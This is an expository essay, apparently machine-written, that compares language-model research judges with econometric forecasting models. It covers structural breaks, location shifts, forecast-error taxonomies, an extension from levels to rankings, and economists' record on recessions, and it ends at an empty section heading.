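# Structural breaks and forecast failure as a model for learned research judgment

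## Learned research judgment and the problem of structural breaks

Learned research judgment is the output of a research judge, a language model that has learned from records of past research to predict which new research ideas will succeed. Several research groups published such models in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems were starting to propose and run experiments in large numbers and there was a need to choose among the proposals. Econometricians, the economists who fit statistical models to data, have dealt for decades with a weakness that research judges may share. A model fitted to one period can forecast well until that period ends and then go badly wrong. Economists call the end of such a period a structural break.

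### Research taste and the shortage of tests

Researchers call research judgment "taste". In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the word for judgments about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *My research process*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it more widely, to include every decision in a project that has no obvious route to the right answer, down to which anomalies deserve a second look. The post also describes taste as mostly learned rather than innate. If people can learn it from experience, a model might learn it from records of other people's experience, and research judges are built on that possibility. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to work on it). Comparing two methods for the same goal is a tactical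 judgment, while predicting which papers a field will cite is closer to a strategic one.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that AI systems for research often generate hundreds of candidate methods for a single goal. Nobody can run hundreds of experiments to sort them, and each failed idea uses up labour and computing time, so there is a practical need to judge ideas before testing them. Suppose a laboratory has 400 ideas, of which one in twenty would work, and can test only 20. If it picks at random, it should expect one success. A judge that doubled the hit rate among the ideas picked would raise the expected number to two.

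Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same shortage in its safety work, where it has far more promising directions than researchers to follow them. It responded by running teams of Claude agents in parallel, which propose ideas, run experiments and share findings and code. This eases the shortage of researchers and makes the choice of direction matter more. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) call judging proposals a high-leverage step in safety research, because some proposals are much more important or tractable than others and a poor initial choice can waste a great deal of time. When one judge ranks ideas for many agents, its mistakes also affect all of them.

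### The recipe for a research judge

The judges differ in detail but are built in much the same way. Developers collect descriptions of past ideas, remove anything that reveals the result, and pair each description with the idea's recorded outcome. They train a language model to predict the outcome from the description, then apply it to ideas whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

Most of the design work goes into defining the outcome. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI methods. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers and labelled the idea that scored higher on more of the benchmarks as the winner. Both ideas in a pair had to come from the results of one paper, because different papers may use different settings, which would make the comparison unfair. This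 gave them 6,000 pairs for training. Mule and colleagues worked from public leaderboards, and each of their 11,488 pairs concerns performance on one benchmark.

Citations cover more fields than benchmarks do, including those with no leaderboards. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints. They matched the papers in each pair by field and date, because older papers and papers in busy fields gather more citations whatever their merit. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used the standing of the publishing journal instead of citations. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing only the research question and its theoretical framing, and trained models to place the pitch in one of four journal tiers.

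When no outcome can be checked, human opinion has to be used instead. The TASTE benchmark scores models on their agreement with experienced safety researchers over 92 pairs of proposals. The best model scored well below the researchers' own estimated agreement.

Training itself is simple to state. Write $g$ for the research goal, $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the two ideas, and $y$ for the label of the better one. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the loss

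$$-\log P(y \mid g, h_A, h_B)$$

as small as possible, which means putting as much probability as it can on the answer that history gave. The main alternative is reinforcement learning: the model writes out some reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the record and 0 if it does not.

A trained judge can shortlist ideas for testing, and it can also be used to train another model to generate ideas, as Tong and colleagues did. Their generator takes a paper and produces a group of follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Over many rounds, the generator's ideas shift towards the kind the judge picks. An outdated judge used in this way would influence which ideas are generated, as well as choosing badly among them.

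A model's training window is the span of past data it is fitted on. In a time-split test, a model is trained on data up to a certain date and tested on later data. Wen and colleagues set that date at June 1, 2024, and required at least one idea in every test pair to be newer.

### Breaks, shifts and failed forecasts

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so that relations estimated before it no longer hold. Think of a commuter who has worked out over the years that every ten minutes' delay in setting off adds five minutes to the drive. Then a bypass opens, and from that day the rule is wrong, though there was nothing wrong with the way the commuter arrived at it. Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with breaks*, define a break as a permanent change in a model's parameters, the numbers that tie its variables together. Casini and Perron (2018),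 in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, write the standard linear version as

$$y_t = x_t'\beta + z_t'\delta_j + u_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the outcome at date $t$, $x_t$ and $z_t$ are the explanatory variables, and $u_t$ is random error. The coefficients $\beta$ stay fixed throughout. The coefficients $\delta_j$ hold only within regime $j$, and each break starts a new regime. The commuter's $\delta$ falls from half a minute of extra driving per minute of delay to perhaps a tenth of a minute after the bypass.

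A location shift is a structural break in the average level of a series. For example, a household that averaged 8 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day buys an electric car and averages 15 from then on.

Forecast failure occurs when outcomes are much further from the forecasts than the model's past errors would lead one to expect. If a bus has kept within three minutes of its timetable all year and now comes twenty minutes late every morning, the timetable has failed. A bus that was always erratic would have to be even later for its timetable to fail. In Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, the econometricians Jennifer Castle and David Hendry name unexpected location shifts as the basic cause of forecast failure. In one of their examples, the Bank of England forecast in November 2021 that British inflation would be 3.4% at the end of 2022, but it turned out to be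 9.2%.

The forecast origin is the date at which a forecast is made, using only the data then available. A forecast of Saturday's weather made on Monday has an earlier origin than one made on Friday, so it would be unfair to hold them to the same standard. Castle and Hendry similarly do not blame forecasters for leaving the pandemic out of a forecast of British output made in December 2019, since they could not have included it. They do consider it bad forecasting to keep missing after the shift is visible.

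Label delay is the time between a judgment about an idea and the outcome that shows whether the judgment was right. This delay can be long. For example, a gardener who chooses between two varieties of apple tree may wait years for the fruit that shows whether the choice was right.

Breaks can also take forms other than a shift in level. The table uses illustrative figures for a series that used to average 10, with errors of 1 in either direction, and a model that keeps forecasting 10 regardless.

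| What changes | Outcomes in the next four periods | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11, 9, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Level: up by 5 | 16, 14, 14, 16 | +5 | 26 |
| Slope: up by 3 more each period | 14, 15, 18, 23 | +7.5 | 68.5 |
| Variance: deviations four times as large | 14, 6, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 |

The errors all have the same sign after either break, but they stay about the same size after the level shift and grow after the change of slope. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat a run of growing, same-sign errors as the signal that a trend has shifted. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, for example, Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, kept predicting the old rate of productivity growth long after that growth had stopped.

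A rise in variance makes forecasts worse even if the average error stays at zero. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) defines a forecast breakdown as worse performance on new data than on the data used for fitting, so a rise in variance alone can cause one. If luck came to play a larger part in which ideas succeed, a research judge would become less accurate even though its preferences were as sound as before, and retraining would do little to restore its accuracy.

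How much a break harms a forecast also depends on which part of the history the method uses. *SynForecast* (2026) tests this on artificial monthly series of 144 observations. Each series has two versions, identical up to a chosen date, after which one has a large level shift. A simple rule that repeats the value from a year earlier lost accuracy only when the break fell within the last season. A smoothing method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy from any break six or more observations back. A neural network whose input was the last 18 observations was barely affected by earlier breaks but did badly with breaks inside that window. All three methods received data up to the forecast origin, whereas a research judge that nobody has updated receives no outcomes from after its training window, so it cannot detect a later break.

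### A research judge as a forecasting model

A learned research judge is like a forecasting model fitted to a training window. The description of the idea corresponds to the explanatory variables, the citation count or benchmark score to $y_t$, and the model's weights to the coefficients. The weights summarize which features of an idea went with success during that window. Tong and colleagues come close to acknowledging this dependence on the period in their formal definitions, where the distribution of a paper's yearly citations depends on the paper and on its "temporal context". The same idea can therefore have better prospects at one date than at another.

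A learned judge might be trained on a period when new model designs usually beat larger training sets. If computing then became ten times cheaper and larger training sets started to win, the judge would keep recommending new designs, possibly as confidently as before, just as the productivity forecasts kept projecting growth along the old trend.

Would a research judge fail at turning points, as economic models do? If it did, could anyone notice in time to act?

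The second question depends partly on the recognition lag, the time between a break and when people establish that it happened. A change of trend in the productivity data around 2011 is obvious now but was unclear at the time. The question also depends on the power of the available tests, the probability that they detect a real break. When a break isn't detected early, forecasters can still use robust devices, which are methods that give up some accuracy in calm periods to recover quickly after a break. The household with the new electric car could forecast tomorrow's use from today's reading instead of from a five-year average. Its forecasts would vary more from day to day, but they would recover within a day or so of the car's arrival.

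One way the analogy might fail is that economists mostly predict levels, while most research judges only rank ideas. Suppose idea A has a value of 6 and idea B has a value of 4. If a break raises every value by 3, a forecast of levels is wrong for both ideas, but A still beats B and the judge's advice is still right. If the break raises only B's value by 3, B wins by 7 to 6 and the advice is wrong. A ranking judge is therefore vulnerable to relative shifts, which are location shifts that raise or lower the value of some research directions compared with others. How often research has relative shifts large enough to reverse rankings is an empirical question. Judges that predict a category lack the protection that ranking gives when all values shift equally. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on older journal records assigned the top tier too often, apparently because standards had since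 risen.

Label delay, however, could put research judges at a disadvantage compared with economic models. A first estimate of national output usually arrives within months, while citations take years to accumulate. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers gather few citations at first and become influential much later. Journal placement is known sooner, but it reflects editors' opinions of the work rather than what the work led to. Benchmark scores can be available as soon as someone runs the experiment.

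A laboratory can retrain a judge whenever it likes, whereas the productivity forecasters kept their old trend for years. Gong and colleagues expect periodic retraining to be necessary. How much it helps depends on how soon after publication a paper can be used for training. Suppose a laboratory retrains every January on citation records for papers at least two years old, and a break comes in July 2027. In January 2029, the newest papers in the training set date from January 2027, before the break. A year later, the set includes six months of papers from after the break, mixed in with all the earlier ones. A judge trained on benchmark results might catch up within a few months of the same break.

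## Theory: why a shift in the average causes forecast failure

From the 1940s, the standard theory of economic forecasting assumed that the forecaster's model matches the process that generates the data and that this process stays the same. If both assumptions hold, the model that explains the past best also forecasts best. But British forecasters failed to foresee the high inflation and weak growth of the 1970s, the spending boom of the 1980s, or the severity of the early 1990s downturn, and simple rules often did better than large models.

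*Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) explains a theory that drops both assumptions. It supposes instead that models are wrong in ways the forecaster doesn't know, and that economies shift unexpectedly. These weak assumptions are enough to work out which mistakes lead to forecast failure and which only make forecasts a little worse. The main cause of failure is a location shift, which is a shift in the average.

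### A shift in the mean, worked through

Take a series in which each value depends partly on the one before:

$$y_t = m + r(y_{t-1} - m) + e_t$$

Here $m$ is the long-run average, $r$ is the share of last period's deviation from the average that carries over, and $e_t$ is random noise with an average of zero. For example, if a café takes £10,000 in an average week, then $m = 10$ in thousands of pounds. If $r = 0.5$, the café takes £11,000 on average in the week after a £12,000 week.

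Suppose the café's owner knows $m$ and $r$ exactly. The best forecast for next week is then $m + r(y_t - m)$. Now a large office nearby closes, and the average moves from $m$ to $m + d$. Next week's takings will be

$$y_{t+1} = (m + d) + r(y_t - m - d) + e_{t+1}$$

and subtracting the forecast leaves an error of

$$(1 - r)d + e_{t+1}$$

This week's takings, $y_t$, have dropped out of the expression, so the average error is $(1-r)d$ in every week after the shift until somebody changes the model.

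If the average falls from 10 to 6, then $d = -4$ and the bias is $0.5 \times (-4) = -2$. If the noise has a variance of 1, the mean squared error rises from 1 to $(-2)^2 + 1 = 5$. With the noise left out, the first four weeks look like this:

| Week after the shift | Forecast | Takings | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.5 | −2 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 6.25 | −2 |

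From the second week on, each forecast is higher than the previous week's takings. The model has a return to 10 built in, so it predicts a partial recovery every week while takings are still falling.

Forecasting further ahead makes the bias larger. A forecast made $h$ weeks ahead is off by $(1-r^h)d$ on average, which is −3 for two weeks and almost the full −4 for ten.

Econometricians used to call models of this type "error-correction" models. Clements and Hendry point out that the models don't correct errors after a shift, because their forecasts return to the average from before it. They are now called "equilibrium-correction" models. The class is very large and includes ordinary regressions, systems of equations in which several series depend on each other's past, and the models of the whole economy that many central banks use.

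### The other sources of forecast error

A shift in the average is one of many reasons a forecast can be wrong. Econometricians list these reasons in a forecast-error taxonomy, which splits the gap between outcome and forecast into parts with one cause each. Parts that average out to zero scatter the errors more widely, while the others make forecast after forecast miss in the same direction.

The number of sources of forecast error depends on how finely one divides them. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) describes seven. *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry and Mizon, 2011) lists eleven, or nineteen when the model needs inputs that somebody else has to forecast. *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry, 2000) derives a taxonomy that doesn't assume any particular kind of model, and again finds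 that shifts in averages and trends are a major cause of systematic forecast failure.

The café example shows how much each source of forecast error matters. These illustrative figures are for forecasts one week ahead, and each assumes that only one thing goes wrong.

| Source of error | In the example | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Nothing else is wrong | 0 | 1 |
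| Estimation | The owner works out $m$ and $r$ from 50 weeks of data | About 0 | About 1.04 |
| Misspecification | The model ignores last week and always forecasts 10 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Mismeasured starting point | This week's figure contains a random error with variance 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Shifted dynamics | $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0, and the average stays at 10 | 0 | 1.33 at first, then 1.25 |
| Shifted mean | The average falls from 10 to 6 | −2 | 5 |

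Noise sets a minimum error for any forecasting method. Estimation error adds little to this, and less as the data accumulate. Clements and Hendry think economists worry too much about overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of the past as well as lasting patterns. They make an exception for samples that are very small relative to the number of variables. This exception matters for a language model, which can memorise much of its training data, so the fair baseline for judging whether it has failed later is its accuracy on held-out ideas from the same years as its training data.

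A misspecified model has the wrong form or the wrong variables. The model that ignores last week has a mean squared error of 1.33, but its past errors were just as large and are a reliable guide to its future ones, so there is no forecast failure. Misspecification can cause forecast failure once averages shift. A café model that leaves out the number of nearby office workers loses little accuracy while that number fluctuates around a steady average, but it loses a lot when the office closes. If a model includes an irrelevant variable, such as the price of umbrellas, a jump in that price will change the forecast even though takings stay the same. A model can also have the wrong average from the start because its data span an old shift that nobody allowed for.

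A mismeasured starting point acts like a short-lived location shift. If the till shows 11 when the true figure was 10, the next forecast is half a unit too high, and the error goes away when someone corrects the figure. The error would last only if the till were always wrong in the same direction.

The oddest result is that shifts in the dynamics are harmless. Clements and Hendry checked this on artificial data with two series, each depending on last period's values of both. They changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the noise while holding the long-run averages fixed, and the data looked almost the same as before. They then moved only the averages, by three standard deviations, and the break was obvious at a glance.

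### Why a better model need not forecast better

The café owner's model had the right form and coefficients until the office closed, so more careful work with the old data could not have improved it. A simpler rule ignores the average and forecasts that each week's takings will equal the previous week's. Before the closure, this rule has a mean squared error of 1.33, against 1 for the owner's model. Once takings have settled at their new level, the rule's error returns to 1.33, while the model's remains at 5.

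Clements and Hendry describe a similar failure in a four-variable model of British M1, a measure of cash and money in current accounts. The model's main equation had held steady for almost a decade and agreed with economic theory. In 1984 banks began to pay interest on current accounts, which gave people a new reason to keep money in them and raised the long-run level of M1. Over the next few years the model repeatedly forecast falls in inflation-adjusted M1 during its fastest rise on record, and almost all the outcomes lay outside the model's 95% forecast intervals.

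The model left out the interest rate on the accounts themselves, which had been zero in most of its data. Adding a missing cause afterwards can help a model explain the past, but it improves forecasts only if someone can also forecast the cause. For example, including oil prices improves many models of inflation, but Hendry and Mizon note in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* that a sudden change in the oil price is at least as hard to forecast as the change in inflation that follows.

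Forecast failure is therefore weak evidence against a model as an explanation. A model can be right about how lower prices affect the number of people who come into the café, yet forecast takings that are far too high because fewer people now work nearby.

The same paper finds the root of the trouble in a textbook theorem. The conditional expectation of an outcome is its average given everything known at the forecast origin. Textbooks prove that a forecast equal to the conditional expectation is right on average, and that no other forecast has a smaller mean squared error. The usual proof splits the outcome into the expectation and a remainder:

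$$y_{t+1} = E_t[y_{t+1} \mid I_t] + v_{t+1}$$

$I_t$ stands for the information available at date $t$. Taking expectations of both sides gives an average of zero for the remainder $v_{t+1}$, which seems to settle the matter. But Hendry and Mizon put a date on the expectation itself. The subscript in $E_t$ means that the average uses the probabilities in force at date $t$, and the outcome comes from the probabilities in force at $t+1$. If these differ, the remainder averages

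$$E_{t+1}[y_{t+1} \mid I_t] - E_t[y_{t+1} \mid I_t]$$

which need not be zero. In the first week after the office closed, the old probabilities gave an average of 10 and the new ones an average of 8, so the "unbiased" forecast was 2 too high.

The same paper also shows that a forecaster who uses only part of the relevant information still makes forecasts that are right on average, though noisier, as long as the probabilities don't change. If the probabilities shift without the forecaster knowing, the forecasts become wrong on average. More data from before the shift can make the forecasts more precise but can't correct this error. For example, giving a research judge another million papers from before a break would only sharpen its estimate of payoffs that no longer apply.

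### British output, 2008–2011

Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, applied the theory to the recession that followed the financial crisis. They used data from the second quarter of 1989 to the end of 2007 to fit a simple equation for the growth of British output at an annual rate:

$$\text{growth}_t = 0.012 + 0.537 \times \text{growth}_{t-1}$$

together with an adjustment for one exceptional quarter in 1990. The equation passed the standard statistical checks on its fit to those years. Its long-run average is $0.012/(1 - 0.537)$, or growth of about 2.6% a year, and that is where its forecasts head whatever has just happened. If average growth dropped to, say, −4%, the formula $(1-r)d$ would put each forecast about 3 percentage points too high.

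Hendry and Mizon then produced one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the start of 2008 to the second quarter of 2011. The equation failed badly as output collapsed. A robust version, which starts from the latest growth rate instead of the old average, roughly halved the typical error over the first five quarters. In the calm years before 2008, the robust version had been clearly less accurate than the original. The theory predicts this pattern after a location shift.

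The comparison covers only one recession, and Hendry and Mizon made it afterwards, knowing what had happened. They call the result consistent with their interpretation, which seems about right. The crisis could also be described as a few enormous shocks to an economy whose average growth hadn't changed. One argument against that reading is that enormous independent shocks seldom come in runs. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability that two successive independent draws are both at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most one in 10,000. After a location shift, outcomes that look extreme relative to the old mean come one after another.

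### Objections to the theory

Changed dynamics can cause forecast failure. The café's equation is equivalent to $y_t = 5 + 0.5y_{t-1} + e_t$. If the 0.5 falls to one-sixth while the 5 stays the same, the average drops from 10 to 6. The first forecast after the change is 3.3 too high, and the bias then settles at 2, as before. Hendry and Mizon proved in 2011 that this can happen even if the model was exactly right before the break and the forecaster knows the future values of all its outside inputs.

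The reply is that changed dynamics cause forecast failure by moving the average. In their 2012 paper, Hendry and Mizon ran simulations in which $r$ fell from 0.8 to 0.4 for five periods. When the long-run average was zero before and after, the forecasts were hardly affected. When the series had an intercept of 10, the same change cut the average from 50 to about 17 and the forecasts were very poor. In another run they halved $r$ and raised the intercept from 10 to 50. The two changes cancelled, so the average stayed at 100 and the forecasts did not fail, even though the model also left out a relevant variable. They add that many combinations of changes produce nearly the same path, so people living through a break may be unable to tell what has changed until long afterwards.

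This defence is somewhat circular. If failure means a run of errors that don't average zero, then more or less by definition it comes from a gap between the average outcome and the average forecast. The theory's substantive claims are that other mistakes are small compared with location shifts and that such shifts are common. The first claim is doubtful when the variance changes, because a large enough rise in variance counts as forecast failure even though the errors average zero. Clements and Hendry partly answer this objection by noting that models that forecast volatility also return to an old average, the average volatility, so a lasting rise in variance is a location shift for those models. That doesn't help a forecaster who cares only about the level.

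The taxonomy at first dealt with shifts at the forecast origin, on the assumption that the modeller had already accounted for older ones. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, found that accounting for older shifts can make forecasts worse. They fitted a one-lag equation to monthly British output in 2019 and 2020, which included the first Covid-19 lockdowns. The equation fitted very badly but forecast January 2021 to June 2022 well. When they added variables to account for the drops and rebounds in particular months, the fit became excellent but the forecasts became poor.

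Their explanation uses the formula for the bias, $(1-r)d$. A large shift that a model doesn't account for pushes the estimate of $r$ towards 1, because a series that has moved and stayed there looks like one that never returns to an average. With an estimated $r$ of 0.95, the café's bias would be −0.2 instead of −2. Eliminating the shifts from the data removes this accidental protection. It can also leave the model with the wrong dynamics if the lockdowns changed those too. Castle and colleagues revised the taxonomy to cover such cases, including a series that is still moving towards a new average when the forecast is made.

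Clements and Hendry concede that gradual drift doesn't fit well with a theory built around sudden breaks. Hendry is an author of all these papers, including the ones that amend the theory, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. The algebra is easy to check, but establishing how often location shifts cause forecast failure in practice takes more evidence than a few well-chosen episodes.

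### From levels to rankings

These results all concern forecasts of levels, but most research judges rank ideas. The following extension to rankings is an original derivation, not a result from the econometric literature.

Let the payoff of an idea be the sum of three parts: $c$, which is common to all research at the time, $\mu$, the average for the idea's research direction, and $u$, the luck of the individual idea. For one idea from direction A and one from direction B, the difference in payoff is

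$$(c + \mu_A + u_A) - (c + \mu_B + u_B) = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (u_A - u_B)$$

The part of a shift that is common to all ideas cancels in the difference $\mu_A - \mu_B$, so it leaves their ranking intact. A relative shift changes that difference.

To put numbers on this, let the luck of each idea be normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and independent of the other's. The difference in luck then has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and the probability that A beats B is

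$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that A pays 5 on average, B pays 4, and $\sigma = 1$. A judge that has learned to prefer A is right 76% of the time. The table shows what happens to that judge if the world changes and it doesn't.

| Change | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | How often "A beats B" is right |
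|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 76% |
| All payoffs rise by 3 | 8 | 7 | 76% |
| Luck matters twice as much ($\sigma = 2$) | 5 | 4 | 64% |
| B rises by 1 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| B rises by 3 | 5 | 7 | 8% |
| A falls by 1.5 and B rises by 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8% |

More luck makes the judge less useful, but can't make it worse than a coin toss. A relative shift can make it worse than a coin toss if the shift is bigger than the original gap between the directions. A smaller shift only reduces the judge's advantage.

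In the last row, if the two directions have equal numbers of ideas, the average payoff over both is 4.5 before and after. Someone who tracked only that average would see no shift, even though the judge's advice on A against B had gone from mostly right to almost always wrong. So for a judge that ranks ideas, the averages that matter are those of the separate directions. The reassuring result about changed coefficients also doesn't carry over to ranking. A change in how much some feature of an idea matters can reverse the order of the ideas even if it leaves the overall average the same and so does little harm to a forecast of the general level.

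A judge in this position can look healthy on a test. Suppose only a fifth of the test pairs set an idea from A against one from B, and the judge is still right on 76% of the rest. After B rises to 7, its total accuracy is

$$0.2 \times 8\% + 0.8 \times 76\% \approx 62\%$$

The judge is now wrong on 92% of the comparisons between directions, but the decline in its score looks modest, and the person reading the score might blame harder test questions.

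The usual way of building pairs makes this more likely. Developers match the two ideas by paper, by benchmark, or by field and date to keep comparisons fair. Pairs matched this closely may seldom compare different research directions, and the pairs that do are the ones a relative shift would upset.

A laboratory choosing what to work on faces the opposite mix. If it has 200 ideas from each direction and money to test 20, a judge that rates A higher will pick all 20 from A. Before the break, this gained the laboratory 1 unit of payoff per idea compared with picking from B. After B rises to 7, it loses 2 units per idea on all 20. The café's forecasts partly adjusted to the shift because each one started from last week's takings. A judge that nobody updates doesn't adjust at all, so its errors include the whole shift, like those of a forecaster looking many weeks ahead.

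## Track records: how economic forecasters did at recessions

If forecasters expect an economy to return to its old average, their forecasts should be too high when a recession starts and stay too high for a while. Published forecasts let us check this. Since October 1989, the company Consensus Economics has surveyed economic analysts, monthly in most countries, and published their average growth forecast. Each calendar year gets up to 24 forecasts, from January of the year before to December of the year itself.

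### Missed recessions, 1989–2014

In *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (2000), Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared average private-sector forecasts for 1989 to 1998 with what happened, and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) used data up to 1999 and counted 72 recessions in 63 countries, defining a recession as any year in which output fell. In April of the year before the recession, the average forecast was for growth in 70 of the 72 cases, and by that October it was still for growth in 68. Forecasters predicted a little over a third of the 72 recessions by April of the recession year, and 50 of them by October.

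A larger study, *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), had similar results. It covered 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. Of the 1,306 country-years in its data (each being one country in one year), 153, or 12%, were recessions.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, of 153 | Average error in recession years (percentage points) | False alarms, in 1,153 other years |
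|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 (3%) | −5.9 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 (9%) | −4.8 | 18 |
| April of the recession year | 84 (55%) | −2.0 | 27 |
| October of the recession year | 118 (77%) | −0.4 | 33 |

Forecasters did see trouble coming, but they didn't lower their growth forecasts enough. They lowered them in 134 of the 153 cases between April and October of the year before, and in 147 over the next six months. For example, in January 2007 the average forecast for American growth in 2008 was about 3%. It was still about 1¾% in September 2008, nine months into the recession, as Loungani and Tamirisa (2009) show in *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* Output fell by 0.3% that year.

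The worldwide slump of 2008–09 was no easier to predict than earlier, more local recessions. On VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research, Hites Ahir and Loungani counted 62 recessions in those two years. By September of the year before each recession, the average forecast had predicted none of them. In September 2009, when the slump was already evident, forecasters predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010 and were right about three.

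These counts treat a forecast of 0.1% growth before a fall of 0.1% as a miss, although it was nearly right. The recessions are also far from independent, since 40 of the 153 happened in 2009. The studies share an author and many of the same forecasts, so they amount to one long record rather than several. But the average errors are much too large for the definition of a miss to explain them, and forecasts for the 1990s look as bad as those for 2008–09.

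### A newer test, using models

Statistical models are a useful comparison because they have no customers to please. In *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?*, Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, tested three models on American data from August 1999 to May 2026. For each month, they refitted the models using only the figures available at that date and estimated the probability of a recession within the next six months. One model used "hard" data such as output, employment and interest rates, another used "soft" data such as consumer surveys and the tone of the news, and the third used both.

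The researchers counted a probability of 25% or more as a warning. Of the 316 months they could score, 43 had a recession within the following six months. The hard-data model gave a warning in 17 of those 43 months and 17 false alarms in the other months. The soft-data model gave a warning in 23 of the 43, but it also gave 64 false alarms.

The model that used both hard and soft data did best at this range. At the end of September 2007 it put the probability of a recession at 88%, mostly because housing and interest-rate data had begun to signal one that summer. It did much worse in 2001, when its estimate peaked at 38% about six months after the recession had started. Neither the hard-data nor the soft-data model gave any warning of the 2020 pandemic recession.

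The success in 2007 is less impressive than it looks because Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues chose the methods and data series knowing when the recessions had come, although they kept later figures out of the models. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) shows how much that can matter. Its recession detector held up under several shorter training windows but got worse when the window ended in 2005, before the financial crisis. The paper suggests that the patterns in output that mark a recession may change from one cycle to the next. This is the closest parallel in the recession literature to applying an old research judge to new research, though it concerns a handful of recessions in one country.

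Recessions are hard to recognise even after they have begun. In late August 1990, a month into an American recession, Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, told colleagues that anyone who thought one had started was almost certainly wrong. The committee that officially dates American recessions has taken about seven months on average to announce that one has begun. Anyone training a model with those dates as labels has to wait at least until the announcement.

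### The American recession of 2023 that never came

In the international record, misses far outnumber false alarms. The United States in 2023 was a spectacular exception.

By late 2022, American inflation had reached its highest level in decades and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly. Many economists expected this to cause high unemployment and a recession, as it had in the 1970s. In October 2022, Bloomberg Economics put the probability of a recession within 12 months at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). *Why So Many Economists Were Wrong About Recession* (Cowen, 2023) cites a poll from that December in which 85% of economists predicted a recession in 2023.

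Output had also fallen for two quarters in a row in early 2022, a common rule of thumb for a recession. But employment and spending never fitted a recession, and statisticians later revised one of the two quarters to show growth (Fortune, 2024).

The most trusted warning came from the yield curve, which compares interest rates on government debt of different lengths. Lenders normally want a higher rate for ten years than for three months. When short rates are higher than long ones, the curve is "inverted". This tends to happen when investors expect the central bank to cut rates, as it usually does in recessions. According to the Oman Observer's *New economic rules shatter US bonds' crystal ball*, an inversion had come before every modern American recession, by an average of 19 months, with one false alarm, in the 1960s. The ten-year rate fell below the two-year rate in July 2022. It fell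 below the three-month rate that November and stayed there through most of 2024.

In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), 38 forecasters put the risk of falling output at between 44% and 49% for each quarter of 2023, which implies nearly two quarters of decline on average. Yet the median growth forecast was positive for every quarter and 0.7% for the year. The 16 participants in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022) were more pessimistic, and expected output to shrink at an annual rate of 1% in the second half of 2023.

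The economy did not shrink in any quarter. The median quarterly forecasts implied growth of about 0.9% from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023, but the economy grew by 3.1%, as *Economists Predicted a Recession. So Far They've Been Wrong* reports. Unemployment stayed low. The former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, who had argued that inflation would not fall without higher unemployment, later pointed to cheaper oil and other supplies, and to the credibility the central bank had gained by raising rates so firmly. Forecasters were slow to stop expecting a recession. Late in 2023 the Philadelphia Fed survey still showed a 32% risk of decline in the current quarter, and the risks it showed for the following three quarters had risen.

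According to one explanation in The Hill, the yield curve misled people because investors were asking for unusually little extra interest on long-term debt, so the prospect of a few rate cuts was enough to invert the curve. Falling inflation also gave the central bank a reason to cut rates without a recession. If that is right, the meaning of an inversion had changed, and anyone relying on its history had run into a structural break. But one failure is weak evidence of a break. Even if every inversion had the same 90% chance of correctly predicting a recession, there would be about a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in ten inversions.

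This episode also shows a weakness in the international counts. An and colleagues count a false alarm only if the average growth forecast for the year is below zero. A forecast of 0.7% would count as a correct prediction of no recession, whatever the forecasters said about the risks. The count of 8 to 33 false alarms therefore probably leaves out many occasions when forecasters warned their customers of a recession that did not happen.

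### Why forecasters miss recessions

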